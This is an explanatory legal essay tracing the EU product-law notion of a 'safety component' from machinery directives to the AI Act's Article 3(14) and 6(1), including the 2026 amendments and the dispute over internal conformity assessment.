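# The "safety component" in EU product law and the AI Act's high-risk classification

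## Where the term comes from: safety components in EU machinery and product law

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and places its heaviest duties on another group of systems, which it calls "high-risk". Some systems are high-risk because of where people use them, for instance in recruitment or policing. Article 6(1) sets the rule for when AI inside a product, such as a lift, a toy or a heart monitor, is high-risk.

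An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. First, its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must intend it as a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, in which an independent body helps check it before it goes on sale.

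*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and postpones the high-risk duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028.

Almost every term in the rule is older than the Act. "Conformity assessment" belongs to the general EU system for the safety of goods. "Safety component" comes from machinery law, where it has had a fairly narrow meaning for more than thirty years. Typical examples are guards, sensors and emergency stops.

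### How EU product law works

Before the EU had common rules, each member state regulated machines in its own way. These differences obstructed trade, though they did not necessarily lead to different levels of safety, according to the preamble to the European Union's Directive 98/37/EC, *The approximation of the laws of the Member States relating to machinery* (1998). In May 1985 the member states' governments agreed on what became known as the New Approach, under which EU law would set the safety goals and European standards bodies would work out the technical means of reaching them.

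The current machinery law, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), begins with essential requirements, which are binding but general. For example, if a hoist carries people between fixed landings and they could strike something as the carrier moves, the carrier must have doors with an interlock that prevents dangerous movement until the doors close. The requirement does not specify the type of lock or the wiring.

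Harmonised standards provide that detail. These are voluntary technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A manufacturer may use its own solution instead. But if it follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

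Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with drawings, a risk assessment and test results. For most machines, it does the whole assessment itself. For 23 higher-risk categories, including certain circular saws and metal presses, it may do so only if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has appointed to carry out these assessments. The notified body may, for example, test a sample of the machine before issuing a certificate or refusing one with reasons.

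Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, and for most machines no outsider has checked that claim. The machine can then be sold anywhere in the EU. National authorities may not obstruct its sale on safety grounds, but they must act against a machine that turns out to endanger people.

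In 2008 the EU overhauled this system and created the New Legislative Framework. The framework rests mainly on a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance (No 765/2008) and a decision (No 768/2008/EC) that serves as a template, with standard definitions, duties and assessment procedures for later product laws. The 2006 directive predates the template and deals with manufacturers and their representatives. The law that replaces it follows the template by adding separate duties for importers and distributors. The AI Act follows the same pattern, with the provider in the manufacturer's place, and also uses harmonised standards, notified bodies and CE marking.

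### The first definition, 1993

Under the original Machinery Directive of 1989, a company that built a press was responsible for the guards on it, because they were part of the machine. The directive did not cover a company that sold only guards. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/44/EEC* (1993), which was mostly about machines that lift people, extended the rules to safety components that manufacturers sell separately.

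Under the 1993 definition, a safety component is a component that the manufacturer places on the market "to fulfil a safety function when in use" and whose failure "endangers the safety or health of exposed persons". A part had to pass both tests. Interchangeable equipment, such as an attachment that gives a tractor a new function, had its own rules.

The manufacturer declared what safety function a component served. The preamble refers to components "the safety function of which is declared by the manufacturer", and the declaration of conformity had to name that function unless it was obvious from the description. When a notified body examined a component, it had to verify that the component was suitable for the declared function. Five kinds of component were added to the list for stricter assessment, including devices that detect people and structures that protect a driver when a vehicle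 rolls over. The Council reserved the CE marking for machines, so safety components did not yet carry it.

Directive 98/37/EC then combined the 1989 directive and its amendments into a single text. It made no substantive change for safety components, keeping both the 1993 definition and the recital about the manufacturer's declaration.

### Four conditions, 2006

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal in 2001, reported that the definition had caused "many problems of interpretation". It suggested replacing the definition with an exhaustive list of safety components, which a committee could update as technology changed. A closed list is easy to apply, but it would not cover a new kind of protective device until the committee added it.

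The legislators preferred to sharpen the definition and add a list of examples. Under Article 2(c) of the 2006 directive a component is a safety component only if all four of these things are true:

- it serves to fulfil a safety function;
- its maker places it on the market independently;
- its failure or malfunction endangers the safety of persons;
- the machine can function without it, or with a normal component in its place.

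The last condition was new. The condition about danger no longer mentioned "health", but this apparently had little effect, since the list of examples includes systems that extract harmful emissions and devices that reduce noise. That list has 17 entries and is only indicative. In its guide to applying the directive, the European Commission confirms that a component that meets the definition counts even if it is not listed, and cites the air filters in a machine operator's cabin. Safety components now also carry the CE marking, because the directive treats them as "machinery" in the broad sense. The definition was unchanged in the consolidated text published thirteen years later (European Union, 2019).

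Suppose a worker loads metal sheets by hand into a stamping press. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams between two posts, runs across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain sends a signal to the control system, and the press stops before the tool comes down.

The light curtain serves a safety function because its only purpose is to stop the press. A sensor manufacturer sells it separately to press builders and factories. If it fails to detect a hand, the press may crush the hand. The press can stamp metal just as well without it, though more dangerously. All four conditions hold, so the curtain is a safety component. It also belongs to one of the 23 higher-risk categories, "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", under which the European Commission explicitly names light curtains. Its manufacturer therefore needs a notified body unless it follows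 harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

Whether the curtain is a safety component depends on how it reaches the market as well as on what it does. If the press builder makes its own curtain and fits it to its own press, the law treats the curtain as part of the press rather than as a safety component. The press as a whole must then meet the essential requirements.

If an outside supplier also sells the controller for the press's motor separately, the controller meets the condition about separate sale. It also meets the condition about danger, because a fault could do just as much harm by starting the motor while a hand is under the tool. But it is not a safety component, because its job is to drive the press, the press cannot move without it, and it is already the ordinary part, so there is no more ordinary one to replace it with. The European Commission classes such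 parts as "purely operational components", though it accepts in the same passage that many machinery components are critical for people's health and safety.

Although the definition leaves out the controller, the builder of the press must still show that faults in the control system's hardware or software do not lead to hazardous situations. The definition only determines which parts need their own conformity assessment in addition to the machine's. I think this is the most important point about the old notion, because it explains why a narrow definition was tolerable.

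One version of a part can also be a safety component while another is not. The European Commission lists motor drives as safety components if they have a built-in protective function, such as cutting the motor's torque as soon as someone opens a guard. The press needs a drive to run, but a normal drive without the protective function would be enough, so the last condition holds. A hydraulic valve can likewise be a safety component if its maker specifies it for safety functions as well as normal production, but a similar valve marketed only for production is not one.

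Machinery law therefore requires that a safety component's failure would cause danger, but that alone is never enough to qualify a component as one. The AI Act's definition joins safety function and danger on failure with "or", so either is enough.

### Software and the "safety function", 2023

The 2006 definition does not specify whether a "component" can be software. The European Commission interprets safety components as physical devices, so software that performs a safety function does not count if a company sells it separately, but a physical device containing the same software does. Suppose a program analyses camera images and stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. A camera unit with the program installed would be a safety component, but the program sold as a download would not, even though the program provides the protection in both cases.

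The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, removes this distinction. It is due to replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Article 3(3) defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software", so the download counts as well. The Commission's 2021 draft already contained the words "physical or digital component", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2021) shows. According to the preamble to the final text, the reform stems from a February 2020 Commission report on artificial intelligence, the internet of things and robotics, which found gaps in existing product safety law, including the 2006 directive.

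The rest of the definition changed little. A component must now be "designed or intended" to fulfil a safety function, whereas the directive's wording was "serves to fulfil". It must still be placed on the market independently, its failure must endanger people, and the product must be able to function without it or with a normal component in its place. Software that a robot manufacturer writes for its own robots is not placed on the market independently, so it remains part of the robot.

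The regulation also defines "safety function" for the first time. Under Article 3(4), it is a function that serves a protective measure designed to eliminate a risk or, if that is not possible, to reduce it, and whose failure could increase that risk. Most of this definition was already in the Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, so the legislators largely turned existing guidance into binding law. A program that steers a robot arm from one point to another does not perform a safety function, even though its failure may injure someone, because steering is not a protective measure.

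The Machinery Regulation, which gave the AI Act the term "safety component", has since moved from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply to machinery directly, but only through machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the transfer.

### Other products, other terms

Annex I of the AI Act also lists laws on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and other products, and these laws do not share the machinery definition of "safety component".

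The Lifts Directive (2014/33/EU) identifies "safety components" by a closed list, not a general test. The list includes locks for landing doors, devices that stop a car from falling, and overspeed limiters. The machinery directive's list of examples contains much the same items, for use in construction site hoists and other machines outside lift law. However, the European Commission explains that a door lock for a passenger lift needs a notified body, while the manufacturer's own checks are enough for a similar lock on a construction hoist. A manufacturer can use the hoist lock on a lift only if the lock first passes one of the procedures in lift law.

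Pressure equipment law (Directive 2014/68/EU) uses the term "safety accessories" for devices that protect a vessel or pipe from exceeding its permitted limits, typically a safety valve on a boiler. The directive on equipment for explosive atmospheres (2014/34/EU) is broader, covering safety, controlling and regulating devices outside the hazardous area if they are necessary for or contribute to the safe functioning of equipment inside it. The regulation on gas appliances (2016/426) uses the term "fittings", which also includes controlling and regulating devices. A regulator that a gas boiler needs in order to run can therefore be a fitting, whereas machinery law would not treat the equivalent part of a press as a safety component because it is purely operational.

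Regulation (EU) 2017/745 sorts whole medical devices into risk classes, mainly by their intended purpose and the harm they could do, and does not rely on the notion of a safety component. Software can be a medical device in its own right, so a program that searches X-ray images for tumours falls under the regulation as a product, without having to be a component of a machine. For such a program, the relevant part of Article 6(1) of the AI Act is the wording on an AI system that is itself the product.

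## What makes an AI system a safety component

Since the product laws share no definition of "safety component", the AI Act has its own, in Article 3(14). A component of a product or of an AI system qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system", or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The second test, the failure test, covers parts that were not designed for protection.

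Machinery law has some of the same elements but combines them differently:

| Element | Machinery law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Necessary, but not enough alone | Enough alone |
| Danger on failure | Necessary, but not enough alone | Enough alone |
| What must be in danger | People | People or property |
| Separate sale | Necessary | Irrelevant |
| Product can function without the part, or with a normal one | Necessary | Irrelevant |

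Suppose the builder of the stamping press fits a motor controller that uses AI to set the speed of each stroke. Machinery law treats the controller as purely operational, but under Article 3(14) it is a safety component if a fault could start the press while a worker's hand is under the tool. This applies even if the builder wrote the software itself and never sold it separately.

The AI Act's broader definition makes sense because classification as a safety component helps decide whether the high-risk duties apply at all, whereas machinery law requires a safe control system whether or not it is a safety component. The high-risk duties address risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, bias and poor robustness, and complement the product laws, as the European Union explains in the preamble to the 2026 amendment. If the AI Act used the machinery definition, the duties would not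 apply to an AI motor controller as a component, however dangerous its faults.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already contained the "or" and the reference to property. The legislators changed little more than "system" to "AI system". The Commission proposed the new Machinery Regulation on the same day as the AI Act, but that regulation requires a safety component both to serve a safety function and to create danger if it fails. The difference between the two drafts was unlikely to be an oversight.

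### Is the definition independent of the product laws?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment on 19 May 2026, call Article 3(14) an "autonomous definition". On this view, a provider working out whether its system is a safety component under Article 6(1) should ignore the definitions in the product laws. The Commission's reason is that it wants the term to be applied uniformly across sectors.

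Article 6(1) supports this reading. It applies whether or not a company markets the AI system separately from the product, so machinery law's requirement that a safety component be sold separately cannot be part of the test. Some product laws, such as the one on medical devices, have no general definition of a safety component. The legislators also borrowed openly when they wanted another law's definition, as in the 2026 amendment, which defines small and medium-sized enterprises by reference to a Commission recommendation. Article 3(14) refers to no other law.

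On the other side, the Commission itself writes in the draft that classification under Article 6(1) depends on existing product law and works alongside it. Having two definitions also makes compliance harder for manufacturers, who may have to treat the same part as a safety component under one law but not the other. This will be especially awkward in machinery law, which is due to gain requirements for AI safety components as defined in the AI Act while keeping its own narrower definition.

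These are good reasons to want a single definition, but they do not show that the legislators adopted one. The Commission has the better argument based on the text. However, its guidelines will not be binding, and it acknowledges in the draft's introduction that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The safety function

An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Operating inside a regulated product is not enough. The Commission would look for the intended purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

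The simplest case in the draft is a computer vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and makes the robot slow down or stop. The provider intends it to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component. The Commission also includes systems that address the danger only indirectly, such as one that checks safety-related parts for wear or one that supervises another safety system in real time.

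Because the provider defines the purpose, it might be tempted to present a protective system as a convenience feature or to rule out dangerous uses in the small print. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a high-risk use if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently limit its use, the intended purpose includes high-risk uses. The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

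### The failure test

The failure test gives the provider less control, because it depends on what happens when the system goes wrong. The European Commission interprets failure broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, late responses, outages and gradual declines in performance. The cause may be a programming error or something external, such as data in an unexpected format.

The danger must be more than theoretical in the product concerned. For example, a fault might put the product into an unsafe state, keep it there or block a protective response. Harm includes injury, illness, serious psychological trauma and damage to property, but excludes purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience.

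The Commission does not specify how likely the danger must be. It also alternates between saying that a system's failure "would" endanger people and that it "could", which covers far more systems. The binding text uses "endangers" in Article 3(14) and "would endanger" in one of the 2026 additions, which favours the narrower "would" reading.

Two of the draft's cases concern home heating. In the first, an AI system adjusts combustion in a gas appliance to save energy. Although this is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance is built so that a fault in the system could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. In the second, an AI system learns the household's habits and schedules the heating to match. It is not a safety component because its failure would only leave the house cold or the bill high.

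The condition about how the appliance is built suggests that a manufacturer could take the combustion optimiser outside the definition by adding an independent device that shuts off the gas in time, whatever the optimiser does. The Commission does not say this explicitly. Unless such devices are taken into account, almost any AI system that controls a burner will be a safety component. Taking them into account would give manufacturers a reason to install them, but a provider that sells only the software may not know which appliances have one.

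An AI system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles also meets the failure test, because a malfunction could injure a passenger. In the Commission's example, the provider's aim is efficient operation, although obstacle detection looks like a safety function anyway. Lane assistance in a car is a clearer example. The provider may intend it to improve the driver's experience, but it could cause a collision by steering unexpectedly. By contrast, an AI system that recommends music in a connected toy has no safety function, and its failure endangers nobody.

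A possible objection to this approach is that Article 6(1) covers an AI system that the provider *intends* to be used as a safety component, and the maker of a combustion optimiser has no safety aim. The Commission's reading works if the provider only has to intend the system for a particular place in the product, and the failure test then determines whether a part in that place is a safety component. Otherwise the failure test would add almost nothing to Article 6(1), since it would apply only to systems that providers already intended to provide protection.

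### What changed in 2026

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amending regulation did not change the definition. The European Parliament introduced two limits on the notion in its amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 26 March. The first would have made a safety component high-risk only if the product or AI system needed it to comply with EU safety requirements. The second would have excluded functions intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, optimisation or convenience from safety functions, unless their failure would directly create risks to health or safety.

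The compliance condition would have brought the AI Act closer to machinery law. A press can stamp metal without a light curtain, but it needs the curtain or some other safeguard to be lawful. But a gas boiler can be lawful without an AI combustion optimiser, so Parliament's text would probably have excluded the optimiser even where its failure could poison a household. One could argue that the optimiser's correct functioning is still necessary, because a boiler with a faulty optimiser is not safe enough to comply, but the condition would then exclude very little.

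The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, entered the negotiations with no proposal on the definition. The negotiators' comparison of their positions, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows the new wording of Article 3(14) only in the column for the draft agreement. They reached that agreement on 6 May, as recorded in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It left out Parliament's compliance condition and made three changes:

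- Article 3(14) now defines the safety function by its intended purpose, which must be to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) provides that, despite this exclusion, a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

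Although the Commission's draft guidelines came out after this agreement, they still quote the old Article 3(14) and do not discuss the two new paragraphs. Their account of the safety function does closely follow the agreed preamble, so the worked examples will probably remain in the final guidelines, which had apparently not been published by early December 2026.

### How much the amendment narrows the notion

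According to the European Union, the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems were safety components, and it risked classifying systems as high-risk when they weren't dangerous enough to justify it. The version that the Council of the EU confirmed in May warned of "a disproportionate scope". This is a reasonable concern for industry, because lifts, boilers and pressure vessels have safety laws precisely because they can hurt people, and a cautious lawyer can imagine an accident involving almost any of their parts.

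The new exclusion removes very little. A convenience system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component under Article 6(1b). One whose failure would endanger neither people nor property was not a safety component under the old definition either, at least as the Commission interprets the safety function. The exclusion can therefore only affect systems that have no safety purpose and whose failure endangers property but not people.

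Suppose a fault in an AI system that optimises a boiler could cause a leak and ruin the floor, with no risk to anyone's health. Article 3(14) on its own would make the system a safety component, but Article 6(1a) excludes it. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so the system seems to remain excluded.

"Health and safety" in Article 6(1b) may be shorthand that covers both persons and property. The paragraph mentions neither, and Article 3(14) treats property as something whose safety can be at risk. On this reading, the leaking boiler's optimiser is still a safety component and the exclusion removes nothing. The drafting history is weak evidence against this reading, because between the May agreement and the final regulation the legislators added "or property" to the preamble's explanation of the safety function but not to Article 6(1b).

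Either way, the draft's six cases are classified as before: the robot's vision system, the dangerous combustion optimiser, the lift door system and lane assistance are safety components, while the heating scheduler and the music recommender are not. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a British society for technology law, describes the deal as a narrowing. But it notes that systems which merely assist users or optimise performance avoid automatic high-risk duties only if their failure creates no health or safety risk. Most systems that meet this condition were not safety components before the deal either.

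Providers mainly gain certainty. The provider of a harmless convenience feature can now rely on a binding article instead of non-binding guidance. The new definition also makes it harder for an authority to argue that a system has a safety function its provider never intended.

The case against the amendment is that it may weaken protection in practice, even if it hardly changes the definition. The provider decides what the system is for and first judges whether a failure would hurt anyone. Article 6(3) separately exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of how people use them, but a provider relying on this exemption must document its assessment before selling the system. Article 6(1a) has no such requirement. "User assistance" and "automation" could also describe a lot of software that moves cars and machines, and a provider in a hurry may overlook Article 6(1b). The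 product's risk assessment should catch some of these mistakes, but it need not record why the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply.

### Critical infrastructure

The term "safety component" also appears in Annex III, which lists AI systems that are high-risk because of their use. The list includes systems that providers intend as safety components for managing and running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or utilities that supply electricity, heating, gas or water. These systems can be high-risk without any third-party assessment of a product.

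Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The condition that the infrastructure can function without the system also appears in machinery law, but Article 3(14) leaves it out. If a power grid cannot run without an AI system that balances supply and demand, that system is not a safety component in the recital's sense, even if its failure could cut the power to a hospital.

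Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission limits this exclusion to critical infrastructure and accepts that a cybersecurity component in a product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. An AI system that detects intruders in a water company's network would therefore not be a safety component, but a similar system that protects the controls of a lift could be.

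A recital probably cannot narrow the term "safety component" this much. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles, and Article 3(14) defines the term for the whole Act. The system that balances the grid meets the failure test in that definition if a blackout would endanger patients. Article 6(1b) strengthens the case for treating the system as a safety component, because it makes no exception for infrastructure. The grid operator's best reply is that Article 6(1b) only limits the exclusion in Article 6(1a), and that Recital 55 is the clearest evidence of what the legislators meant by a safety component in Annex III.

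## Which products count: the third-party assessment condition

Under Article 6(1)(b), an AI safety component is high-risk only if the law governing the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment. Suppose an AI system sets the speed of a packaging machine. A fault could crush a worker's hand, so the system is a safety component under the failure test. But packaging machines are not in machinery law's higher-risk categories, so their manufacturers may do the assessment themselves, and the AI system is not high-risk.

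The AI Act relies on each product law to determine which products are dangerous enough to need an outside check. The European Commission presents this in its draft guidelines as a way to keep the burden off low-risk products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a classification taken from other laws does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. The packaging machine is a fair example, since the duties that address such risks do not apply to its AI system.

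### When an outside body takes part

Most of the product laws in Section A of Annex I build their procedures from a common set of modules, which Decision 768/2008/EC letters from A to H:

| Modules | Role of a notified body |
|---|---|
| A (internal control) | None |
| A1, A2 | Production stage only; an accredited body inside the manufacturer's company may do the work instead |
| B, followed by C, C1, C2, D, E or F | Examines the design under B, and has a role in production under all the others except C |
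| D1, E1, F1, G, H, H1 | Takes part at both the design and production stages |

The AI Act's third-party assessment condition mainly separates module A from the other conformity assessment modules. Modules A1 and A2 are harder to classify because they allow testing by a body inside the manufacturer's own company, which is hardly a third party.

Not every law in Annex I uses the modules. The two medical device regulations have their own procedures, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, and cars need type approval from a public authority. The German car industry association, VDA, complains in its *Stellungnahme zur Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026) that the draft guidelines explain the third-party condition almost entirely through the modules, and asks whether type approval meets it. It probably does, because an authority outside the company has to approve the vehicle, and if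 that did not count, there would be little reason to list vehicle law in Annex I.

### When the AI system is itself the product

An AI system can also fall under Article 6(1) as a regulated product in its own right, whether or not it is a safety component. According to the European Commission, this route applies if the provider places the system on the market independently, the system has its own intended purpose, and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. Whether such a system is high-risk under Article 6(1) then depends only on whether it must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under that law.

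Medical software is the most important case. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa under medical device law, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. Manufacturers need a notified body to assess devices in class IIa or above, but can assess most class I devices themselves. An AI program that searches X-ray images for tumours is therefore high-risk. Medical software that neither informs such decisions nor monitors the patient's body is normally in class I, and an AI system of that kind is not high-risk under Article 6(1). A manufacturer may therefore change its software's status under both laws by narrowing the software's intended purpose.

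Under the Machinery Regulation, a separately sold program that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close is a product in its own right. Part A of Annex I lists the categories that always need assessment by a notified body, whatever standards the manufacturer follows. One entry covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another covers machinery with such systems built in, if they have not been sold separately. In that case, the notified body examines only those systems.

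If the robot program falls under the entry for safety components, it is high-risk even if the robot it protects needs no notified body. That depends on the term "self-evolving", which fits a program that keeps learning in the factory but less clearly fits a model that learned from images before it went on sale and has not changed since. If the term does not cover such a model, the program still belongs, like the light curtain, to the category of protective devices that detect people. Its status would then depend on how the dispute over internal control is resolved.

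In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asks the Commission to confirm that a separately sold AI safety system is not high-risk unless it is itself a regulated product. This is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1), under which separate sale makes no difference. A door-control program that a lift manufacturer buys from a supplier is as much a part of the lift as one the manufacturer wrote itself.

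### The dispute over internal control

Some product laws require a notified body only if the manufacturer has not followed harmonised standards. The European Commission names toy law, the Machinery Regulation and the law on radio equipment. The hand-loaded stamping press is an example, since it belongs to one of the machinery categories with this option. A press builder whose AI motor controller could injure someone might argue as follows:

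1. Article 6(1)(b) applies only if the law requires a third-party assessment of the product.
2. Machinery law allows internal control for a press if the builder applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.
3. Internal control involves no third party.
4. The law therefore does not require a third-party assessment of a press whose builder has applied those standards, and the AI controller in it is not high-risk.

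Many businesses had assumed something like this, according to *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The argument follows the ordinary meaning of "required", since people don't normally call a step required if they can lawfully avoid it. Jacobs and colleagues also paraphrase the condition as a "mandatory" third-party assessment.

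The European Commission accepts that the press builder may use internal control, which involves no third party, but denies that this changes the classification. In its view, the option gives manufacturers flexibility in how they demonstrate compliance but does not let them decide whether their AI is high-risk. Classification depends on how the law treats the type of product, and the law singles out these presses for more than ordinary self-assessment.

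This avoids some odd results. On the literal reading, two identical presses with identical AI controllers could be classified differently because one builder followed the standards for presses and the other had a notified body assess its press. The first builder would have none of the high-risk duties, even if those standards did not cover AI.

The Commission also makes a broader but weaker claim. Article 6(1)(b) refers to third-party assessment, not to equivalent mechanisms, yet the Commission writes that the decisive factor is "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, and that internal control counts as such scrutiny where it depends on harmonised standards. If a law made certain standards compulsory and never involved a notified body, the Commission's formula would seem to cover products that the text of the article does not.

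#### The toy recital

The Commission cites Recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, in support. The recital concerns toys that have AI safety components and require a third-party assessment. If the manufacturer can opt out of that assessment by applying harmonised standards, its choice "should not affect the classification as a high-risk AI system".

This statement of the Commission's view is very clear, and it comes from the Parliament and the Council, which also adopted the AI Act. But it is a recital in a different law that came more than a year after the AI Act, and it deals only with toys. The Commission applies the same logic to machinery with little argument beyond the word "similarly". A manufacturer of presses could reply that the legislators knew how to address the problem and did so only for toys.

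#### The amended Article 43(3)

The AI Act itself now contains better evidence in Article 43(3), which sets the assessment procedure for providers of high-risk AI in Section A products. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the article allows manufacturers with the option of internal control to use it only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. The article also provides that classification under Article 6(1) does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, "including, where applicable, an option to rely on harmonised standards".

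On the literal reading, this makes little sense, because a manufacturer that used the option would have no high-risk AI under Article 6(1) and so no reason to apply the AI standards as well. The condition about AI standards could still serve a purpose where AI in such products is high-risk through Annex III instead, such as a system in a toy that recognises a child's emotions. But that would not explain the added sentence, which is expressly about classification under Article 6(1).

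According to the preamble, internal control remains an option for products "in which a high-risk AI system is embedded", and Article 6(1) does not automatically require a notified body to assess them. The legislators evidently thought a product could contain high-risk AI and still go through internal control. This supports the Commission's conclusion, but not its broader wording about enhanced scrutiny.

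The literal reading is weak but still arguable, because the legislators left Article 6(1)(b) unchanged when a few words could have settled the matter, and because machinery has moved to Section B, where Article 43(3) does not apply. But Article 6(1) governs both sections in the same words, and it would be strange if "required" had a different meaning for machinery than for toys.

Manufacturers cannot yet make much use of the option. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Quality management is a separate provider duty, not one of the requirements that manufacturers must cover under Article 43(3). Unless more standards or common specifications are available before August 2028, a toy manufacturer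 with high-risk AI will need a notified body.

#### How industry and testing bodies responded

William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), another law firm's commentary, concludes that the internal-control route "is now closed". That is too strong for a non-binding draft, but companies can sensibly assume it when planning products. Osborne Clarke expects that most of the analysis will now concern whether a system is a safety component or a regulated product. This also seems exaggerated, because the third-party condition still excludes AI in any product whose manufacturer may use internal control without following harmonised standards. Such products include the packaging machine and much other machinery.

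ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from an association of small software developers, calls the third-party requirement the "gating condition". ACT wants the Commission to state clearly that AI in products "subject only to self-assessment" is not high-risk, and to map which of the Annex I laws require an outside assessment. The Commission's reasoning already leads to that result for products like the packaging machine. For the press, ACT's wording could support either side, because a press is subject only to self-assessment when its builder follows the standards. The map would be useful in any case, since a small supplier may not know the procedures for every product that uses its software.

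The VDA welcomes the Commission's statement that a system must both be relevant to safety and require third-party assessment, but takes no position on internal control. BSA's response does not address the subject.

Testing companies, which earn money from outside assessment, tend to want more of it. In *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), listed in the German parliament's lobbying register, the country's testing association, TÜV-Verband, says it seeks the highest possible level of protection, especially for high-risk AI. In an earlier statement to the parliament on the draft Act, Buehler explained why the association objected to letting providers of high-risk AI certify their own systems. The Commission's reading gives the testers part of what they want by making more AI systems high-risk, but Article 43(3) still lets some manufacturers avoid a notified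 body.

#### A toy car with automatic braking

Suppose a company makes an electric ride-on car for small children. An AI system monitors the path through a camera and brakes before the car hits a wall or another child. The system has a safety function, so it is a safety component. The company applies harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements for the toy and chooses internal control.

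The braking system is not high-risk on the literal reading, but it is on the Commission's reading, which is the better one. The company may then keep internal control only if it also applies standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the toy standards do not cover automatic braking, the system is high-risk on both readings, because toy law then requires a notified body.

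### Assessments for reasons other than safety

A product may need a notified body for reasons unrelated to safety. Radio equipment law, which applies to most products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, covers both safety and efficient use of the radio spectrum. The European Commission notes that manufacturers can always use internal control for the safety requirements, even without harmonised standards. For spectrum use, they need a notified body if they have not applied harmonised standards. If needing a notified body for spectrum use were enough to meet the third-party condition, an AI safety component could become high-risk because of how the product uses the radio spectrum.

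Under Article 6(1c), which the 2026 amendment added, a product does not meet the condition if it needs a third-party assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". Examples are radio spectrum distribution and electromagnetic interference, provided that they do not affect health and safety. Interference that could disable a medical device would still count as a health and safety risk.

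The Commission had suggested a similar limit in its draft, but as part of the definition of a safety component. That limit would have disregarded only interests beyond "health, safety and fundamental rights". Article 6(1c) does not mention fundamental rights, so if a connected toy needed assessment by a notified body only because of data protection rules, that assessment would apparently no longer count. This fits BSA's view that Article 6(1) is about health and safety, while Article 6(2) and Annex III deal with fundamental rights.

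Because of the word "solely", a single safety reason for the assessment is enough to make the product count. For example, radio equipment law can require certain devices to give access to emergency services. If a manufacturer needed a notified body for that requirement, it would be hard to argue that the assessment had nothing to do with health or safety.

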